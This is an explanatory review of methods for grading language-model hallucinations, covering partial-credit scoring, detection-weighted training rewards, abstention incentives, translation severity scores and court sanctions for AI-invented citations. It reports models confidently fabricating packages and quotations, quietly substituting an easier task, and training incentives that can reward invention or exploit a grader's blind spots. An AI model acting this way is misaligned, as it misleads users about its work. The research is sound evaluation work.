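Sometimes a diagnostic code is incomplete rather than false. In an example from *MTDiag* (2026), a set of simulated medical consultations, a model answers I21.0, a type of heart attack, when the full code is I21.02, which also identifies the artery. Under the scoring rules, this counts as under-specification, not as an error about the category of disease.

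Ordinary questions have answers at several levels of detail too. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, proposed a way to grade them called GRANOLA QA. Each question has a list of correct answers, ordered from the most detailed to the least. For "Where was Fiona Lewis born?" the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. The grader finds the most detailed entry that the model's answer matches and computes two scores. Accuracy is 1 if the answer matches any entry and 0 otherwise. Informativeness is

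e^(−λ(*i* − 1)),

where *i* is the position of the matching entry and λ controls how quickly the credit falls. If λ is 0.5, Westcliff-on-Sea scores 1, Essex 0.61 and England 0.37. An answer that matches nothing scores zero.

Yona and colleagues were partly responding to a pattern they had noticed in models' answers. When they repeatedly asked ChatGPT when the economist Mark Bils was born, its answers included 22 March 1958, 19 May 1958 and 15 August 1958. All three dates are wrong, but the year is right. Answering just "1958" would give the user the part the model seems able to get right, without a false day and month.

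One method samples several answers from a model and returns what they have in common. In a test with a mid-sized version of Google's PaLM 2, the usual way of answering got 50% of questions wrong. Both this method and letting the model say "I don't know" cut that to between 35% and 37%. But the model abstained on about 20% of questions when it was allowed to say "I don't know" and on only about 7% when its sampled answers were combined, because combining them produced more answers that were correct but less detailed.

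GRANOLA QA gives credit for partial knowledge without crediting a false statement. This weakens the case for rewarding near misses, at least where a vaguer true answer is available. If a model can reliably give only the year, a grader can award half a point for the year alone and doesn't need to award it for a date with an invented day and month. Yona and colleagues point out that vague answers are easier to guess, which is a weakness of this approach. For example, a model could answer "Russia" for anyone with a Russian-sounding name.

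Researchers continue to use the GRANOLA questions. *Granuscore* (2026) draws on them for a general measure of how detailed a text is. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, use them for both training and testing, and add a scoring rule for dates and places that penalizes errors. A wrong answer loses one point and an abstention scores zero. A correct date earns

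log(1000 / *w*) / log(1000 × 365),

where *w* is the length in years of the period that the answer covers. The formula treats an answer that covers a whole millennium as worthless and an exact day as worth one point. For Albert Einstein, who was born on 14 March 1879, it gives these scores:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| 14 March 1879 | 1 |
| 1879 | 0.54 |
| The 1870s | 0.36 |
| The 19th century | 0.18 |
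| "I don't know" | 0 |
| 10 March 1879 | −1 |

The last answer is only four days off, yet it scores far below "the 19th century". If a model is certain of the year and has a probability *p* of getting the full date right, giving the full date earns 2*p* − 1 on average. This is better than giving the year alone only if *p* is above about 0.77. The rule scores true answers by how detailed they are but gives all wrong answers the same penalty.

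Ellinger and Groh's results suggest that models have a lot of partial knowledge of this kind. Ministral 3 3B, a small open model, got 38.4% of birth and death dates right. When the researchers cut its answers down to the year, 74.5% were right. So on more than a third of the questions, the model had the right year but added a day or month that was wrong or that the reference could not confirm.

Cutting every date down to the year also throws away the full dates that the model knows. Ellinger and Groh therefore trained models to choose the level of detail themselves. For each question about a date or place, they sampled 20 answers and trained the model to give the most detailed value that at least 16 of them shared, whether or not it was true. For dates, Ministral's average score rose from −0.24 to 0.30, compared with 0.15 for giving only the year. But the largest model they tested, Gemma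 4 31B, scored 0.16 after training and would have scored 0.30 by giving only the year.

### Ranking fabrications by behaviour

Graded scores do not necessarily measure closeness to the truth. In *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024) asked models to rate how faithful a text was to its source. One test sentence changed a booking charge from 1,078.84 to 899.50 Canadian dollars. Another kept the right charge but added that this was roughly the price of a new iPhone 14. The researchers expected the lowest rating, 1, for both. Their scale measures how much of a text lacks support, without distinguishing altered facts from added ones.

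*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, September 2026) presents a benchmark that grades fabrications by what the model does. It tests 17 open models on 270 programming requests that no one can satisfy, for example because they involve a software package that does not exist or contradict a theorem. In 54% of cases the models wrote code that relied on something invented or impossible, and in 31% they refused. One request asked for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", a JavaScript package that has never existed. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, configuration options and a security tip, and 15 of the other models also treated the package as real.

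Dasu and colleagues distinguish hallucinations from ordinary bugs by asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the program without replacing what it is built on. A loop that stops one step early is a bug, but importing a package that does not exist is a hallucination, because someone has to find a different package. This resembles the argument that near misses deserve leniency because they are repairable. The models were good at one such repair. When a request misspelt the name of a real package, they hallucinated only 14% of the time, compared with 94% for made-up JavaScript packages.

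The benchmark sorts hallucinations into four behaviours:

| Behaviour | What the model does | Share of hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Confident fabrication | Writes complete code with no warning | 66% |
| Hedged compliance | Says the request may be impossible, then writes the code anyway | 19% |
| Task substitution | Quietly solves a different problem or drops a requirement | 13% |
| Degenerate output | Gives placeholders, repeated text or no answer | 1.5% |

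Dasu and colleagues call a hallucination more severe when it is harder to detect and harder to fix. They rank confident fabrication as the most severe behaviour because the user gets no sign that anything is wrong. In one case, gpt-oss 120B invented a quotation from Intel's processor manual and built a data structure that relied on it. The shares in the table are approximate because a model assigned the behaviour labels, and they matched a human's in only 67% of the 42 cases checked.

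Dasu and colleagues also recorded when a programmer's tools would catch each hallucination. About 47% of the hallucinations install, import or call something that does not exist, so the code would fail before running. Another 43% would run without errors but do something other than what the comments or explanation describe. For instance, a model may write ordinary working code and label it with the name of a fictional algorithm. Confident fabrications that run make up 21% of all hallucinations, and they consider these the worst case for a developer.

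Dasu and colleagues' ranking fits the case for a lighter penalty in one respect, since it puts confident invention at the top. But they rank it there because it comes without warning, regardless of how far it is from the truth. By that standard, task substitution could arguably take the top place in their own benchmark. They describe it as the hardest behaviour to catch, because the code does solve a real problem, and 88% of those cases would run.

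## The case for a heavier penalty on errors that people miss

Dasu and colleagues' ranking implies that the worst hallucination in code is one that nobody catches. If so, a grader could set each penalty by how easily people miss the error. A small slip may deserve a larger penalty than an absurd invention that readers notice and throw away, because readers who overlook the slip go on to use it.

Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, makes this argument about software. A call to a method that does not exist produces an error message as soon as the program runs, and the programmer or the model can then fix the call. Code that runs but does the wrong thing is more dangerous. But Willison counts only invented references as hallucinations. Under Dasu and colleagues' broader definition, many hallucinations produce no error message, so people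 cannot rely on error messages to reveal them.

### Expected harm

The argument rests on a short calculation. If *d* is the detection rate for some kind of error and *C* is the cost of an error that people miss, the expected harm is

(1 − *d*) × *C*.

Suppose a journal's copy-editor searches for the title of every paper in a bibliography but never follows the arXiv numbers. These figures are made up:

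| Error | Detection rate | Cost if it reaches print | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented paper | 95% | 40 hours | 2 hours |
| Swapped number | 10% | 10 hours | 9 hours |

An invented paper does four times as much harm as a swapped number if both get into print, but swapped numbers do more harm on average because the editor nearly always misses them. Invented papers would do more harm on average if the editor caught more than 80% of swapped numbers, as an editor who clicked on every link probably would. Errors that the editor catches also take time to fix. If replacing each invented paper takes an hour, its average harm rises to about three hours, still well below the nine hours for a swapped number.

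Safety engineers make a similar calculation to decide which steps of a process to fix first. *Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, a glossary entry from the US health agency AHRQ, describes how they combine the likelihood of a failure, the chance of detecting it and its impact. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* uses a version in which experts rate severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three ratings. A training reward already accounts for frequency, because a model that makes an error twice as often is penalized twice as often. The penalty for a single error therefore needs to reflect only its severity and the chance that people miss it.

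AHRQ also warns that different teams can assign different risks to the same process. Penalties based on how easily people notice an error have the same weakness, since a copy-editor, a specialist and a newcomer to the field would miss different errors.

### A reward based on what people miss

In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (November 2026) applied the detection half of this calculation to training models that answer questions about images. They built a set of 2,728 items. In some, the model has to check a claim about a photograph or correct a false one. In others, it has to give a short answer or choose between options.

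To learn which false claims people miss, the researchers recruited 65 volunteers. Five of them judged each source item, with 20 seconds to decide whether the text matched the image. A hallucination is *obvious* if at least four of the five judged it correctly. It is *elusive* if at most two did, or if three did and the median response took more than 12 seconds. The final set has 1,114 obvious items, 715 elusive ones and 899 without a hallucination, included to discourage a model from rejecting everything.

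People can reject one false claim about a photograph far more often than another. For a picture of a boy and a goose, all the volunteers rejected a claim about a toy gun that was not there, but only 40% rejected a claim that a pacifier was a blue candy. For a picture of a boat, 80% rejected the claim that the sky was cloudless and 20% rejected the claim that the boat was wooden. The "wooden" boat had already appeared in an earlier experiment by Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, where the median response took only 2.3 seconds, so people were evidently accepting the claim at a glance.

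With only five judgements, one person's answer moves *a* by 0.2. In the earlier experiment, everyone rejected the cloudless sky. A claim that 60% of people would reject has about a one-in-three chance of being put in the obvious group, and nearly the same chance of getting an *a* of 0.4 or less.

The training gives each item a weight

*w* = 1 − *a*,

so errors that more people miss weigh more. A right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer earns

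−*k* × *w*,

where *k* sets the strength of the penalty. At the starting value of 0.5, the four false claims have these weights and rewards:

| False claim | Share who judged it correctly (*a*) | Weight (*w*) | Reward for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy gun | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloudless sky | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Blue candy | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Wooden boat | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 |

The model answers each question eight times. A right answer scores 1 point more than a wrong one on the toy gun question and 1.4 points more on the boat question, so the training signal from the boat question is 40% stronger. Many training procedures divide each score's distance from the group average by the spread of scores in the group. Pang and colleagues leave out this division because each group has only two possible scores, so dividing would turn 1 and 1.4 into the same number and cancel the weights.

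The weights also leave out the cost *C*. If people miss an error about a wooden boat as often as one about a hairline fracture, the two errors carry the same penalty.

### The risk budget

The strength of the penalty changes during training. For every question with human ratings, the researchers multiply *w* by the share of the model's answers that are wrong. They average these products to get the model's *risk*. If six of eight answers about the boat are wrong, that question contributes 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The developer sets a budget for the risk. The penalty grows while the risk is above the budget and shrinks while it is below.

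In the formula for the reward, *k* is a multiplier λ divided by the share of training questions that have human ratings. After each round, λ changes by

0.1 × (recent risk − budget),

and stays between 0 and 1. With a budget of 0.1 and a recent risk of 0.2, λ rises by 0.01. "Recent risk" is a running average that gives the newest round a fifth of the weight, so one unlucky round has little effect.

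Pang and colleagues modified DAPO, an existing training procedure that discards a question if all eight answers are right or all are wrong, because there is then nothing to compare. A risk estimate based on the remaining questions would leave out those the model always gets wrong, so the researchers measure risk before DAPO discards anything. When they measured it afterwards, accuracy on elusive items fell by 2.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

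The budget also helped. Setting it to zero, so that the penalty never relaxes, lowered elusive accuracy by 3.1 to 5.1 points compared with the full method.

### Results for three models

Pang and colleagues compared their method with DAPO using a reward for accuracy alone. They used three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models. The table shows the percentage of test items answered correctly.

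| Model | Elusive, base model | Elusive, accuracy only | Elusive, new method | Obvious, accuracy only | Obvious, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 27.9 | 44.5 | 54.2 | 76.6 | 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.9 | 58.9 | 64.7 | 82.6 | 82.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 32.7 | 56.8 | 65.1 | 80.6 | 82.0 |

The new method raised accuracy on elusive items by 5.78 to 9.72 points over accuracy-only training, and on obvious items by at most 1.4. Overall accuracy rose slightly. When the researchers removed only the weighted penalty, elusive accuracy dropped by 7.4 to 11.9 points, so the weights seem to account for the gain. Adding the weighted reward to two other training procedures, PPO and GRPO, raised elusive accuracy by 4.1 and 5.2 points.

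A simpler version with a fixed penalty provided much of the benefit. On LLaVA, it reached 63.8% on elusive items, close to the full method's 65.1%. On both Qwen models, the best fixed penalty gave slightly higher overall accuracy than the full method but lower accuracy on elusive items. A developer may therefore have to choose between fewer errors in total and fewer errors that people miss.

The researchers also tested whether people could spot the errors that remained. Three versions of LLaVA described the same images, and the researchers picked 100 sentences with errors from each version's descriptions. Ten people judged whether each sentence fitted its image, without knowing which version had written it. They also saw some correct sentences, so rejecting every sentence would be a mistake.

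| Version | Errors that people detected | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70.0% | 12.4 seconds |
| Accuracy-only training | 60.0% | 13.2 seconds |
| New method | 77.2% | 11.8 seconds |

Accuracy-only training made the model right more often, but people had more trouble spotting its remaining errors. The new method improved both accuracy and people's ability to spot errors. The study gives no margins of error. A cautious estimate that treats each sentence as one observation puts the 95% margin for a difference between two versions at about 13 points. The 17-point gap between the two kinds of training is larger than that, but the new method's 7-point lead over the base model and the 10-point drop after accuracy-only training could each be due to chance.

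The sample is also a poor guide to how many undetected errors a user would meet, because it holds 100 errors per version regardless of how often that version makes errors. It excludes errors subtle enough to fool the researchers. The researchers also prompted the models to describe the images "boldly" and to make specific guesses about blurry details, which produces more hallucinations than an ordinary request would.

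### One penalty per question

The weight *w* is set per question, so the method applies a flat penalty to all wrong answers to the same question. Suppose the model is asked what the boat in the photograph is made of. The wrong answers "wood" and "chocolate" would both lose 0.4 points, although nobody would believe "chocolate".

It therefore doesn't push a model toward errors that people can see. It makes the model learn more from questions where people are easily fooled, which fits the test results. The detection rate in the human study was probably higher because training removed more of the subtle errors and left a larger share of blatant ones.

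A penalty for each answer would follow the expected-harm argument more closely, but people would have to judge the model's own mistakes. Each round of training used 63 questions with eight answers apiece, so five judgements per answer would come to 2,520 per round. A developer could train a second model to predict which errors people miss, though the model in training might then learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes.

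### Hard to spot and close to the truth

An easier alternative would be to assume that people overlook near misses and catch fabrications, and to penalize near misses more. Some evidence supports this assumption. In *MedHallu* (2025), a test built on false medical answers, the answers that reliably fooled detector models were closer in meaning to the right answer. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) graded factual errors at three levels of severity, and every automated measure detected the more severe errors more easily.

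But a subtle error need not come from partial knowledge. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) sorts confident errors by rewording the question or changing the model's settings. If any of these changes produces the right answer, the model had the knowledge but failed to use it. If none does, the knowledge is probably missing or out of reach. In tests of 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, the detectors had particular trouble with errors caused by missing knowledge. These results count against assuming that an error is half remembered because it is hard to detect, although they come from automated detectors rather than people, and how closely an error resembles the truth is a separate matter from what the model knows.

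The photographs give mixed evidence. Everyone caught the invented toy gun, but most people missed the blue candy, which was a misreading of a real object. Yet when Pang and colleagues sorted all the claims in their set into six types by what a person has to check, the mix of types was nearly the same for obvious and elusive items. With references, the pattern in the two examples can easily reverse. A newcomer who looks nothing up has no reason to doubt an invented paper by "Dorval and Petrie", but might notice that a familiar title has the wrong year.

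Models also show little sign of producing obvious and elusive errors by separate mechanisms. In the April experiment, Pang and colleagues looked for a pattern of internal activity for each type of error and suppressed it while the model ran. On two of the three models, suppressing the "obvious" pattern reduced both types of error more than suppressing the "elusive" one did. On the third, suppressing the "elusive" pattern had the larger effect on both.

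Fabrications can be the more dangerous errors even when they are rare. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) examined 59 confirmed hallucinations in answers about heart treatment. Of these, 39 (about two thirds) were slips in numerical thresholds or in the strength or logic of a recommendation. Only six (10.2%) were fabricated attributions, but the paper calls them the most dangerous category clinically. A fabricated attribution would have to do 6.5 times as much harm as a slip, on average, for the two groups to do equal total harm.

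### When inventing pays

Charging more for near misses than for fabrications creates a further problem. Take the earlier model that has partly learned the Transformer paper's number, with a chance *p* = 0.2 of being right, *q* = 0.5 of a near miss and *r* = 0.3 of a fabrication. Suppose that a near miss now loses two points and a fabrication loses one. Trying to answer scores

0.2 − (2 × 0.5) − (1 × 0.3) = −1.1

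on average. Making up a number on purpose scores −1. The model does better by ignoring what it remembers.

| What the model does | Flat penalty of 1 | Near miss −2, fabrication −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to answer | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| Invents an answer | −1 | −1 |
| Says "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

With these penalties, inventing beats trying whenever a near miss is more than twice as likely as a right answer. In general, if a near miss loses *N* points and a fabrication loses a smaller amount *L*, inventing wins when

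*q* / *p* > (1 + *L*) / (*N* − *L*).

Reducing the near-miss penalty from 2 to 1.5 would raise the limit from 2 to 4, so fewer models have an incentive to exploit a small difference between the penalties than a large one.

Training can push a model toward fabrication without the model planning it. Suppose the model answers a hard question eight times and produces five near misses and three fabrications. The average score is −1.625. The fabrications score above that average and the near misses score below it, so training makes fabrications more likely. If both kinds of error carried the same penalty, training would favor neither.

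The same problem arises in criminal law. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, points out that a thief who would lose a hand for stealing five dollars might as well steal $5,000. Punishments have to rise with the seriousness of the offence to discourage people from committing the worse one. Here fabrication may be the less harmful error, if readers do catch it, but a model that switches from half-remembered answers to invented ones also gives up its chance of being right.

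Another weakness of a heavier penalty is that it works only if the grader catches errors that people miss. Stigler takes the expected punishment to be roughly the chance of punishment times its size. If a near miss gains one point when the grader overlooks it and loses two when the grader detects it, near misses earn points on average whenever the grader catches fewer than a third of them. Pang and colleagues reduce this risk by checking answers against references that people have reviewed.

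Their method also avoids the incentive to invent, because all wrong answers to a question receive the same penalty, so the model gains nothing by changing "wood" to "chocolate" or the reverse. Setting a separate penalty for each wrong answer would target subtle errors better, but it would bring the incentive back.

### Whether abstention removes the problem

On paper, abstention solves it. "I don't know" scores zero and a deliberate invention scores −1, so inventing is never the best choice.

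The heavier penalty still changes which answers a user gets. Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time. If the first model's errors are all near misses, it scores 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 by answering, so it should abstain. If the second model's errors are all fabrications, it scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and should answer. The user then gets no answers from the first model, even though a reader with other clues could correct its mistakes more easily.

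Models also cannot always abstain. Pang and colleagues' grader rejects unnecessary refusals, and the prompt for their human study told the models not to merely say that something was unclear. Even when a model can abstain, training can reward abstention only if the model sometimes tries it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that rewarding "I don't know" reduced hallucinations on multiple-choice questions but not on open-ended ones, mainly because the model rarely abstained on those. If none of a model's eight answers is an abstention, training compares only the attempts, and fabrications can again score above near misses.

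The opposite failure is a model that abstains too much. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions that people had typed into a search engine. When only right answers earned a reward, the model got 56.3% right and 43.7% wrong. When a right answer earned one point, an abstention zero and an error minus one, it got 34.9% right and 11.5% wrong and abstained on the rest. Early in training, many groups of sampled answers contain errors and abstentions but no right answers, and in those groups abstaining always scores above average.

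Gao, Huang and colleagues therefore reward abstention only when none of the model's attempts at a question is right, and they train mostly for accuracy in a first stage. The resulting model answered 42.7% of questions correctly and 16.7% incorrectly. *TIAR* (2026) proposes a reward for abstaining that falls from 1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reported a more extreme collapse in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*. They trained a small model on a mixture of questions where answering everything would lose points on average. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering a set of easier questions fell from 1 to below 0.01. When forced to answer them, it was still right at least 94% of the time. The same part of the model decides whether to answer hard and easy questions,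 so penalties on the hard ones also stopped it from answering the easy ones. A larger model collapsed too, but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

Che and colleagues also show that dividing by the spread of scores can erase the differences between the designer's penalties when most responses are abstentions. If seven of eight responses are abstentions and one is wrong, the wrong one gets an adjusted score of about −2.65 whether it lost one point or two. In that case, a larger penalty for fabrications or for errors that people miss has no effect.

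Their remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and state how confident it is. The model earns points for correct answers and for accurate confidence, and the developer decides afterwards how confident an answer must be before a user sees it. In three runs with the small model, the share of answers confident enough to show rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

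To protect readers from errors they tend to miss, a developer could use the same arrangement to require 90% confidence for an arXiv number and less for a claim that any reader can check. The stricter standard would apply after training, so the model would have no incentive to invent answers. However, it would leave more questions unanswered. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), even a model with well-calibrated confidence may have to withhold a prohibitive share of its answers to become highly reliable.

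## The case for grading an error by the damage it does

Pang and colleagues' reward depends on how often people miss an error, but not on how much harm the error does them. The last of the four rules grades errors primarily by that harm. Its supporters think distance from the truth is the wrong scale, because a tiny slip can be dangerous and a complete invention can be harmless. A model that changes a dose of 5 mg to 50 mg adds only one character but multiplies the dose by ten. If it instead invents a middle initial, turning Dr Anna Weber into Dr Anna M. Weber, the patient will still reach the right doctor, even though the change adds three characters, counting the space.

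### Critical and non-critical errors

In *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter gives an example from software that summarises consultations between doctors and patients. Falsely stating that the patient was vomiting could lead to the wrong care, but falsely stating that the patient's wife was vomiting probably would not. Both statements invent the same symptom, so a measure of distance would probably score them about the same.

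Reiter draws on two studies that label this difference. Moramarco and colleagues (2022) classified errors in consultation notes as critical or non-critical. Schmidtová and colleagues (2025), who studied tourism texts, classified errors as having low, medium or high business impact. Reiter concludes that a system that hallucinates more often can still be the better one if fewer of its hallucinations do damage.

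Anyone applying the tourism labels has to decide whose damage counts. A description that leaves out the motorway beside a hotel could spoil a guest's holiday without losing the hotel a booking, so the guest and the hotel would grade the omission differently.

Some damaging statements are true. Reiter describes a basketball report in which one sentence gives the points of the Grizzlies' top scorer and the next adds that Isaiah Thomas scored 15. Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. Reiter would count this as a hallucination because most readers will wrongly conclude that Thomas played for the Grizzlies. A grader that checks each claim against the match statistics would pass it. The same thing happens in legal work. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes mistakes ranging from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client.

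Grading by damage also rewards a model for being more careful when more is at stake. Under Kalai and colleagues' threshold rule, a model that loses 9 points for a wrong dose and 1 for a wrong middle initial should give the dose only if it is more than 90% confident, and the initial only if it is more than 50% confident. A flat penalty sets the same threshold for both, so the model will either give doses that have nearly a 50% chance of being wrong, if the threshold is 50%, or withhold harmless details that are probably right, if it is 90%.

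### Adding up the errors in a translation

Translation researchers have a well-developed method for turning severity into a score, called *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM). An annotator who reads both languages marks the exact words that are wrong (the *error span*), then gives each span a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style, and a severity level. The version that Reiter cites, from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), has three levels. A major error could mislead the reader, a minor one is noticeable but leaves the meaning intact, and a neutral one is only something the annotator would have put differently.

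Each level has a weight, usually 5 for major, 1 for minor and 0 for neutral. The score is the sum of the weights, so lower is better.

Take a German instruction to a patient: "Nehmen Sie abends 5 mg ein. Bei Schwindel rufen Sie Dr. Anna Weber an." Suppose a model translates it as "Take 50 mg in the evening. If you feels dizzy, call Dr Anna M. Weber." An annotator might score it like this:

| Error span | Category | Severity | Points |
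|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mg | Accuracy (mistranslation) | Major | 5 |
| feels | Fluency (grammar) | Minor | 1 |
| M. | Accuracy (addition) | Minor | 1 |
| Total | | | 7 |

A second translation with the right dose and five minor slips would score 5. It would have more errors but a better score, as it should under Reiter's argument. This ranking depends on the weights, though. If a major error added 3 points, the two translations would tie at 5, and with any smaller weight the translation with the overdose would score better.

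Adding up the points can also rank translations in the wrong order. A third translation with the right dose and eight minor slips would score 8, which is worse than the translation with the overdose, even though the overdose is more dangerous to a patient. Giving major errors more weight only raises the number of minor slips needed to outweigh one. An evaluator can avoid this by counting major errors separately.

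The score also depends on the annotator's judgement. If an annotator considers the extra initial neutral, the total falls from 7 to 6. An excellent translator from German may not know which doses of the drug are dangerous, and if they mark the dose as a minor error, the total falls from 7 to 3.

### Major and minor errors in OpenAI's reports

Developers publish a *system card* with a new model to describe its tests and risks. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), researchers took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had a grading model with web access look for major and minor factual errors in the answers. They then reported two rates. The first is the share of factual claims with an error of either kind, and the second is the share of responses with at least one major error. A chart in the card, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*,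 gives these results:

| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

OpenAI has since replaced these models, but comparing them shows why the second rate is useful. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the share of wrong claims fell by 65% and the share of responses with a major error fell by 78%. Some of that difference arises because the newer model made fewer claims per response, so wrong claims per response fell by roughly 70%. The rest suggests that serious errors declined faster than errors in general, which the first rate alone could not show.

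The first rate counts a minor error as much as a major one. The second excludes minor errors and counts a response with four major errors the same as a response with one. Neither rate needs severity weights, so OpenAI did not have to decide how many small errors equal a large one.

The same card uses flat grades elsewhere. On LongFact and FActScore, two public tests of longer answers, OpenAI's grader marked each claim true, false or unsure. On SimpleQA, the card reports accuracy and a hallucination rate, as does the hallucination section of a later addendum on sensitive conversations. The card for GPT-5.2 apparently still counts responses with a major error. The news site Aigazine puts that model at 5.8% and GPT-5 Thinking at 7.3%. The original card had gpt-5-thinking at 4.8%, so major-error rates from different cards may not be comparable.

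### Invented cases and misdescribed ones

Judges have had to set penalties for errors of this kind because lawyers and people representing themselves keep filing documents with AI-generated mistakes. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* collects the resulting decisions from courts around the world. It had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

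Charlotin labels the material in each filing as fabricated, falsely quoted or misrepresented. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 for a filing based on ChatGPT's research. For that filing, Charlotin's database lists ten fabricated items of case law, one false quotation and seven misrepresented items. According to Social Science Space, fabricated citations were the most common type of incident up to December 2025, and misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent.

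The legal research service Lexis plans finer labels for the decisions it publishes. As UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes them, they are:

- a fictional citation
- a fictional case name with a real but unrelated citation
- a fictional quotation from a real case
- a fictional holding (the legal point that a court decided) attributed to a real case.

A fake case name with a real but unrelated citation has the same effect as the swapped arXiv number, because anyone who follows the citation finds a real document about something else. Lexis and its rival Westlaw have both occasionally linked a fake case to the real one with the same citation. The judge in *Mata* also attached the full text of an invented case to the decision as a warning, and both services briefly carried that text with links to the other fake cases it cited. The damage from an invented case can therefore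 reach people who never saw the original filing.

If courts punished errors by their distance from the truth, fabricated cases would bring the heaviest penalties. Three entries that Charlotin dates to 13 November 2025 show that this is not always so:

| Case | Error | Who filed it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *McNae v. ARAG* | A fabricated case and a fabricated legal rule | People representing themselves | Filing struck and a $100 penalty |
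| *LaRoche v. Sterett* | A false quotation from case law | A lawyer | The lawyer had to file the court's order in all of their pending cases in that court system |
| *Matter of Matos* | Three misrepresentations of case law | A lawyer | Public censure |

Three cases can't establish a pattern, and courts expect more of lawyers than of people who represent themselves. But these cases show that a lawyer who misdescribes real cases can face a serious penalty. False quotations from real rulings can also bring a fine. In a case reported in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a judge found seven quotations that were missing from the original decisions or misrepresented them. The lawyer knew that an earlier draft contained false quotations, asked Claude to correct them, and filed the result without reading it. The judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour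 course.

Judges have also noticed when lawyers remove fabricated material but leave in the claims that do the damage. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal court in Oregon found that deleting fake cases while keeping the statements of law they had supported was not a correction, and called it a coverup, according to the legal-data company Vaquill. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who took the quotation marks off invented passages but left the false legal claims in the brief. A grader that looks only for nonexistent sources would have scored both revised documents as improvements.

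Sanctions are an imperfect guide for grading models because they also depend on how the lawyer behaves afterwards. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, an appeals court imposed a $2,500 sanction and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. According to the law firm Steptoe, another appeals court warned lawyers against "passing off an AI hallucination as an innocent typographical error". If near misses reliably brought lighter sanctions, lawyers would have an incentive to describe every fabrication as a slip.

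### A working link to a misnamed article

That dispute arose in May 2025, when lawyers argued over whether a footnote contained a slip or a fabrication. Concord and other music publishers were suing Anthropic, the maker of Claude, over its use of song lyrics. The two sides disagreed about how many records of users' conversations with Claude the company should hand over. In *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic’s Sampling Proposal*, Anthropic's data scientist Olivia Chen (2025) proposed a million. Her calculation allowed a 25% relative margin of error, which she described as widely accepted for very rare events (paragraph 9).

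A footnote to that paragraph cited "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data", by Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel, in volume 78 of *The American Statistician*. No such article exists, but the footnote's link led to a real one in the same volume, "Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events", by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke.

At a hearing on 13 May, the publishers' lawyer Matthew Oppenheim told the court that the cited study appeared to be an AI invention and asked it to throw out Chen's declaration. According to Law360's *Did AI Co. Anthropic's Expert Cite AI-Hallucinated Study?*, one of Anthropic's lawyers looked up the footnote and suggested that the study was real but the authors' names were wrong. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen said there was "a world of difference between a missed citation and a hallucination", and gave Anthropic time to investigate.

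Two days later, another of Anthropic's lawyers, Ivana Dukanovic (2025), called it "an honest citation mistake and not a fabrication of authority" in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*. A colleague had found the real article through Google, and Dukanovic had given Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but a false title and false authors. The legal team clicked on the link, reviewed the article and corrected the volume and page numbers, but missed the errors in the title and authors. They also missed two smaller errors, a changed title for a Penn State web page and "Lower Windward Environmental LLC" in place of "Windward Environmental LLC".

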